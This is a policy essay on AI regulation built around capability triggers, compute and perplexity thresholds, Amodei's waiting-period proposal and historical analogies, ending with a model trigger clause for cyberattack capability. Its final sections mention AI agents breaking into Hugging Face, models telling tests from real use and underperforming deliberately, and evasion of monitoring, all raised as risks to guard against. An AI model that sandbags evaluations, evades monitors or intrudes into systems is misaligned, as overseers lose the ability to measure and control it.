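Governments sometimes have to decide before the evidence arrives, as the United States did with swine flu in 1976. Early that year, a new flu virus infected soldiers in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion, about 52 and 29 times as much, so the plan made sense even if a pandemic was unlikely.

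The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease that was several times more common among vaccinated people. Settlements and legal costs probably came to another $100 million.

One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Some officials rejected this because distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks began. But most of the human harm came from giving people the vaccine, not from making it. If the government had prepared the vaccine and set a condition for its use, it could have responded later without waiting for production, and without exposing 40 million people to a new risk.

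## Writing a law that does not depend on a correct date

Legislators can prepare for AI now and name in advance the event that calls for stronger action, as the American government could have done with its swine flu vaccine. They would pass a law whose heavier duties take effect only when that event happens. This removes the need to predict the date, but choosing the right event has proved difficult.

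### Instruments in order of burden

Disclosure is the least burdensome duty to place on a company. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should follow evidence and also speed up its production. It recommends incentives to test models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitoring of harm after release. California's SB 53 already requires some disclosure, and a stronger law could also require figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

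Officials also need the skill to judge what companies tell them. Britain has paid for this since 2023, when it put an initial £100 million into what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests leading companies' models, but the companies give it access voluntarily.

A standby power lets officials act later without a new vote. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and can fine the developer if it refuses. Officials still have to decide to use the power, perhaps under heavy lobbying.

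A trigger leaves less to officials' discretion. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

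Several AI companies have adopted policies of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for such a capability, in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without. But companies can rewrite their own policies, so a trigger is more binding when it is written into law.

A required waiting period delays every company it covers, whether or not anything is wrong. American companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days, because a merger is hard to undo. Dario Amodei wants a similar wait before a company uses a stronger AI model to build the next one.

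Legislators can add an expiry clause to any of these measures, but they may renew a law out of habit. The government's power to demand business records under the Patriot Act was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly before it lapsed in March 2020.

| Instrument | If the capability comes early | If it comes late | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Officials may get a warning, but cannot stop anything | Companies file several years of dull reports | The reports cost staff time |
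| Funding for measurement | Testers exist, but their tests may be unfinished | Testers have time to improve | The public pays for skills it needed less than it feared |
| Standby power | Officials can act quickly if they notice | The power sits unused | Officials may misuse it for something else |
| Trigger | The duty begins at once if the test detects the capability | The duty waits | The duty never begins |
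| Waiting period | Testers get some extra time with each model | Research slows before there is a danger | Useful models arrive later for no benefit |
| Expiry clause | The law is in force when people need it | The law may lapse too soon | The law ends without a campaign to repeal it |

### Amodei's proposals and the objections

Amodei combined several of these instruments in a plan in November 2026. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies would also have to wait, probably 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified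 agency would block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

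Anthropic has started its own, shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety researchers may use it. The company also delayed pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

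Critics doubt that the waiting period would achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated it using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using their previous best AI, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two".

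These figures are rough, since the AI Futures Project has admitted that it badly underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, but the reasoning doesn't depend on exact numbers. The wait restricts only the newest model, so it has little effect unless that model is much better than the last one. It may be more useful for giving people time to test the model than for slowing AI development.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead from the start of runaway self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

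Amodei answers calls for a halt by arguing that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. That argument also limits how long a delay he can support. According to Parekh, he says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies did not also wait, a four-month delay would use up one-third to two-thirds of that lead.

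Other critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses this objection by giving the final decision to a public agency. But the agency could then stop a training run even without imminent danger, which Parekh calls close to a "license to train". Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions, and a legislature would need to write one before giving the agency that power.

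The waiting period and the blocking power also need a legal definition of a "significantly more capable" model. A company could get around a vague definition by making many small improvements, none significant by itself.

### Training-compute thresholds

Existing laws mostly identify advanced models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

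On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models are below California's threshold, although some of them advanced the frontier. Many are probably still above the EU's threshold, but Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

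In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover this incident because they relied only on the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The disclosure does not show that every powerful model is below the line. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there replies that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

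The 10²⁶ figure had appeared in an order President Biden signed in October 2023, when no known model had used that much compute. It was in effect a forecast that dangerous models would need at least that much, and better algorithms have made that forecast less and less reliable. If the compute needed for a given result has kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, the requirement fell by a factor of about 27 in the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026. A result that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would now take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold.

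Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American compute threshold to 10²⁵. At the same rate of progress, this tenfold cut would offset only about 27 months of better algorithms. The lower threshold would also cover more companies as chips get cheaper, including some whose models are far behind the frontier.

Compute is still a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can partly check it from the chips the company uses. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute works best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

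The EU's law is closer to that idea because the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

International agreements may be harder to adapt. backslashN cites a proposal to publish new algorithms openly while governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a powerful model needs less compute than the proposal's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

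### The perplexity limit

OpenAI has proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means they are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

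OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as companies demonstrated adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's own results. He concedes that this helps competitors but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

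Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. This can greatly improve a model while hardly changing its loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

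| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If a law had banned models with a loss below 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

The second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Even so, he considers loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute", as quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

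Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.90 directly with an Anthropic figure. A legal limit on loss would need a common set of texts, which an independent body would have to keep secret so that companies could not train on it.

Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer than training compute to the dangers people worry about, but they come later. A regulator can learn a training run's planned compute before the run begins, while testers can't score a model until it is finished, and by then someone may already have stolen or misused it.

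Parekh points out that OpenAI's plan names no government role and no enforcement. A better measure would not fix this weakness. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the essay a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits.

### Anthropic's threshold and who measures it

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", a doubled pace with AI automation as a plausible cause, comes closer to measuring the danger itself. In autumn 2026, people reading much the same evidence gave different answers:

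| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI had not yet doubled the pace |
| Early November | Anthropic, in a filing for investors | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra, from public documents | The company seemed to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had probably not met it |
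| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended filing | The company had met it |

The last two judgements are compatible, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The report of 9 November was about one model, while the filing relied on the company's overall progress and what it expected from future models. But if crossing the threshold had triggered a legal duty, the duty's start date would have depended on which document a regulator read.

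Cotra used METR's published findings to reach her conclusion four days before Anthropic announced the same one. A four-day gap would matter little in law, but the real gap may have been months if Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

To its credit, Anthropic itself announced the crossing, but a company facing an expensive legal duty would have more reason to delay the announcement. An independent body should therefore make the judgement. It should have the right to see the data and, unlike METR, to publish its findings without the company's approval.

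The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The industry would almost have met a legal trigger set at twice the pace of the previous two years that spring. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, not to AI doing its own research.

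Anthropic's second condition deals with this by taking into account what caused the acceleration. But the cause is the hardest part to establish, as the dispute over Anthropic's growing supply of computing power shows. A simpler trigger would depend on whether a model can complete particular research tasks without help, which testers can check directly.

### Two older examples

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 people agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines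 that set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments.

Researchers then tested the danger and found that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 scientists also reported that a mouse virus was far less infectious when its DNA was inside bacteria than on its own. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that January and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special containment. In October 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

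Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, calls this general approach experimental governance, in which regulators and developers start working together early and keep revising the rules. It suited the DNA guidelines well because an agency could change them without waiting for Congress, and scientists could study the feared harm safely on a small scale. The agency also paid for much of the research, so it could cut off funding to a laboratory that ignored the rules. AI is a harder fit because AI companies have their own money, and nobody can safely run a small trial of losing control of a very capable system.

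Britain's Locomotive Acts turned out worse. The steam engines on the roads in the 1860s were heavy, frightened horses and damaged the surface. The 1865 Act limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag and reduced the distance to 20 yards, but still required someone to walk ahead.

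By the 1890s, Britain's rules for traction engines also applied to petrol cars, which weighed far less. Parliament had based the rules on how a vehicle was powered, although the harm came mostly from its weight and noise. The Locomotives on Highways Act exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules in November 1896, more than ten years after Karl Benz built his first car. A compute threshold has a similar fault because it classifies an AI model by how its developer made it instead of the harm it could cause.

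### A model trigger clause

A legislature worried about attacks on power companies could write a clause like this one. Its figures are only illustrations.

1. **Coverage.** This clause applies to any company that spent more than $500 million on developing AI in the past year.
2. **Measure.** A model meets the trigger if it can break into at least three of ten practice networks without human help. The networks must resemble those of real power companies.
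3. **Measurer.** The government's testing institute tests each new model before the company releases it or uses it for ordinary internal work, and again every six months. The company must provide a version without safeguards. The institute publishes the result, and the company may not redact it.
4. **Duty.** If a model meets the trigger, the company must protect it against theft and keep it from the public until the institute finds that its safeguards prevent such attacks.
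5. **Review date.** By 1 March each year, the institute reports on whether the test still resembles real attacks and recommends changes. The institute may update the networks, but only the legislature may change the pass mark.
6. **Expiry.** The duty ends four years after a model first meets the trigger. The testing ends ten years after this law takes effect. The legislature may renew either one by a separate vote, after the institute has reported.

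The clause uses spending to decide which companies to test, so a more efficient algorithm would not by itself take a company outside the law. The threshold is three networks because a model that breaks into three on its own might break into many more with a skilled criminal's help. The trigger should come before the worst danger, early enough for the company to carry out its duty.

Suppose the law takes effect on 1 January 2028. The table compares the clause with a law that imposes the same duty on every new model from the start of the forecast year.

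| | Forecast three years too early | Forecast two years too late |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast year | 2028 | 2031 |
| Actual year | 2031 | 2029 |
| Law with a fixed date | Restricts models for three years before any can do the damage | Leaves about two years without protection |
| Trigger clause | Requires only tests until 2031, then imposes the duty | Imposes the duty in 2029 |

The early forecast puts companies through three years of tests, but it does not keep a safe product off the market. With the late forecast, the institute should find the capability in a new model before the public can use it. If better tools give an old model the capability, up to six months may pass before the next test, which is still much less than two years.

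The expiry dates need as much care as the trigger, because they can make the law depend on a forecast again. If the whole clause expired after three years, it would end on 1 January 2031, just as the capability arrived in the first case. The four years for the heavy duty therefore start only when a model meets the trigger. If no model ever does, the duty never begins and the testing ends in 2038.

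The clause could still fail if the test underestimated a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might do worse in the institute's test networks than in a real attack. A company could also train its model to fail on networks like the institute's. The institute would have to keep its networks secret, compare test results with real incidents, and have enough access to retrain a model that seemed to be underperforming deliberately.

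A trigger also cannot make up for a law that starts too late. If a model gains the capability in 2027, the institute can test it on the first day of 2028 and the duty can begin soon afterwards, but by then someone may already have used the model to attack a power company.
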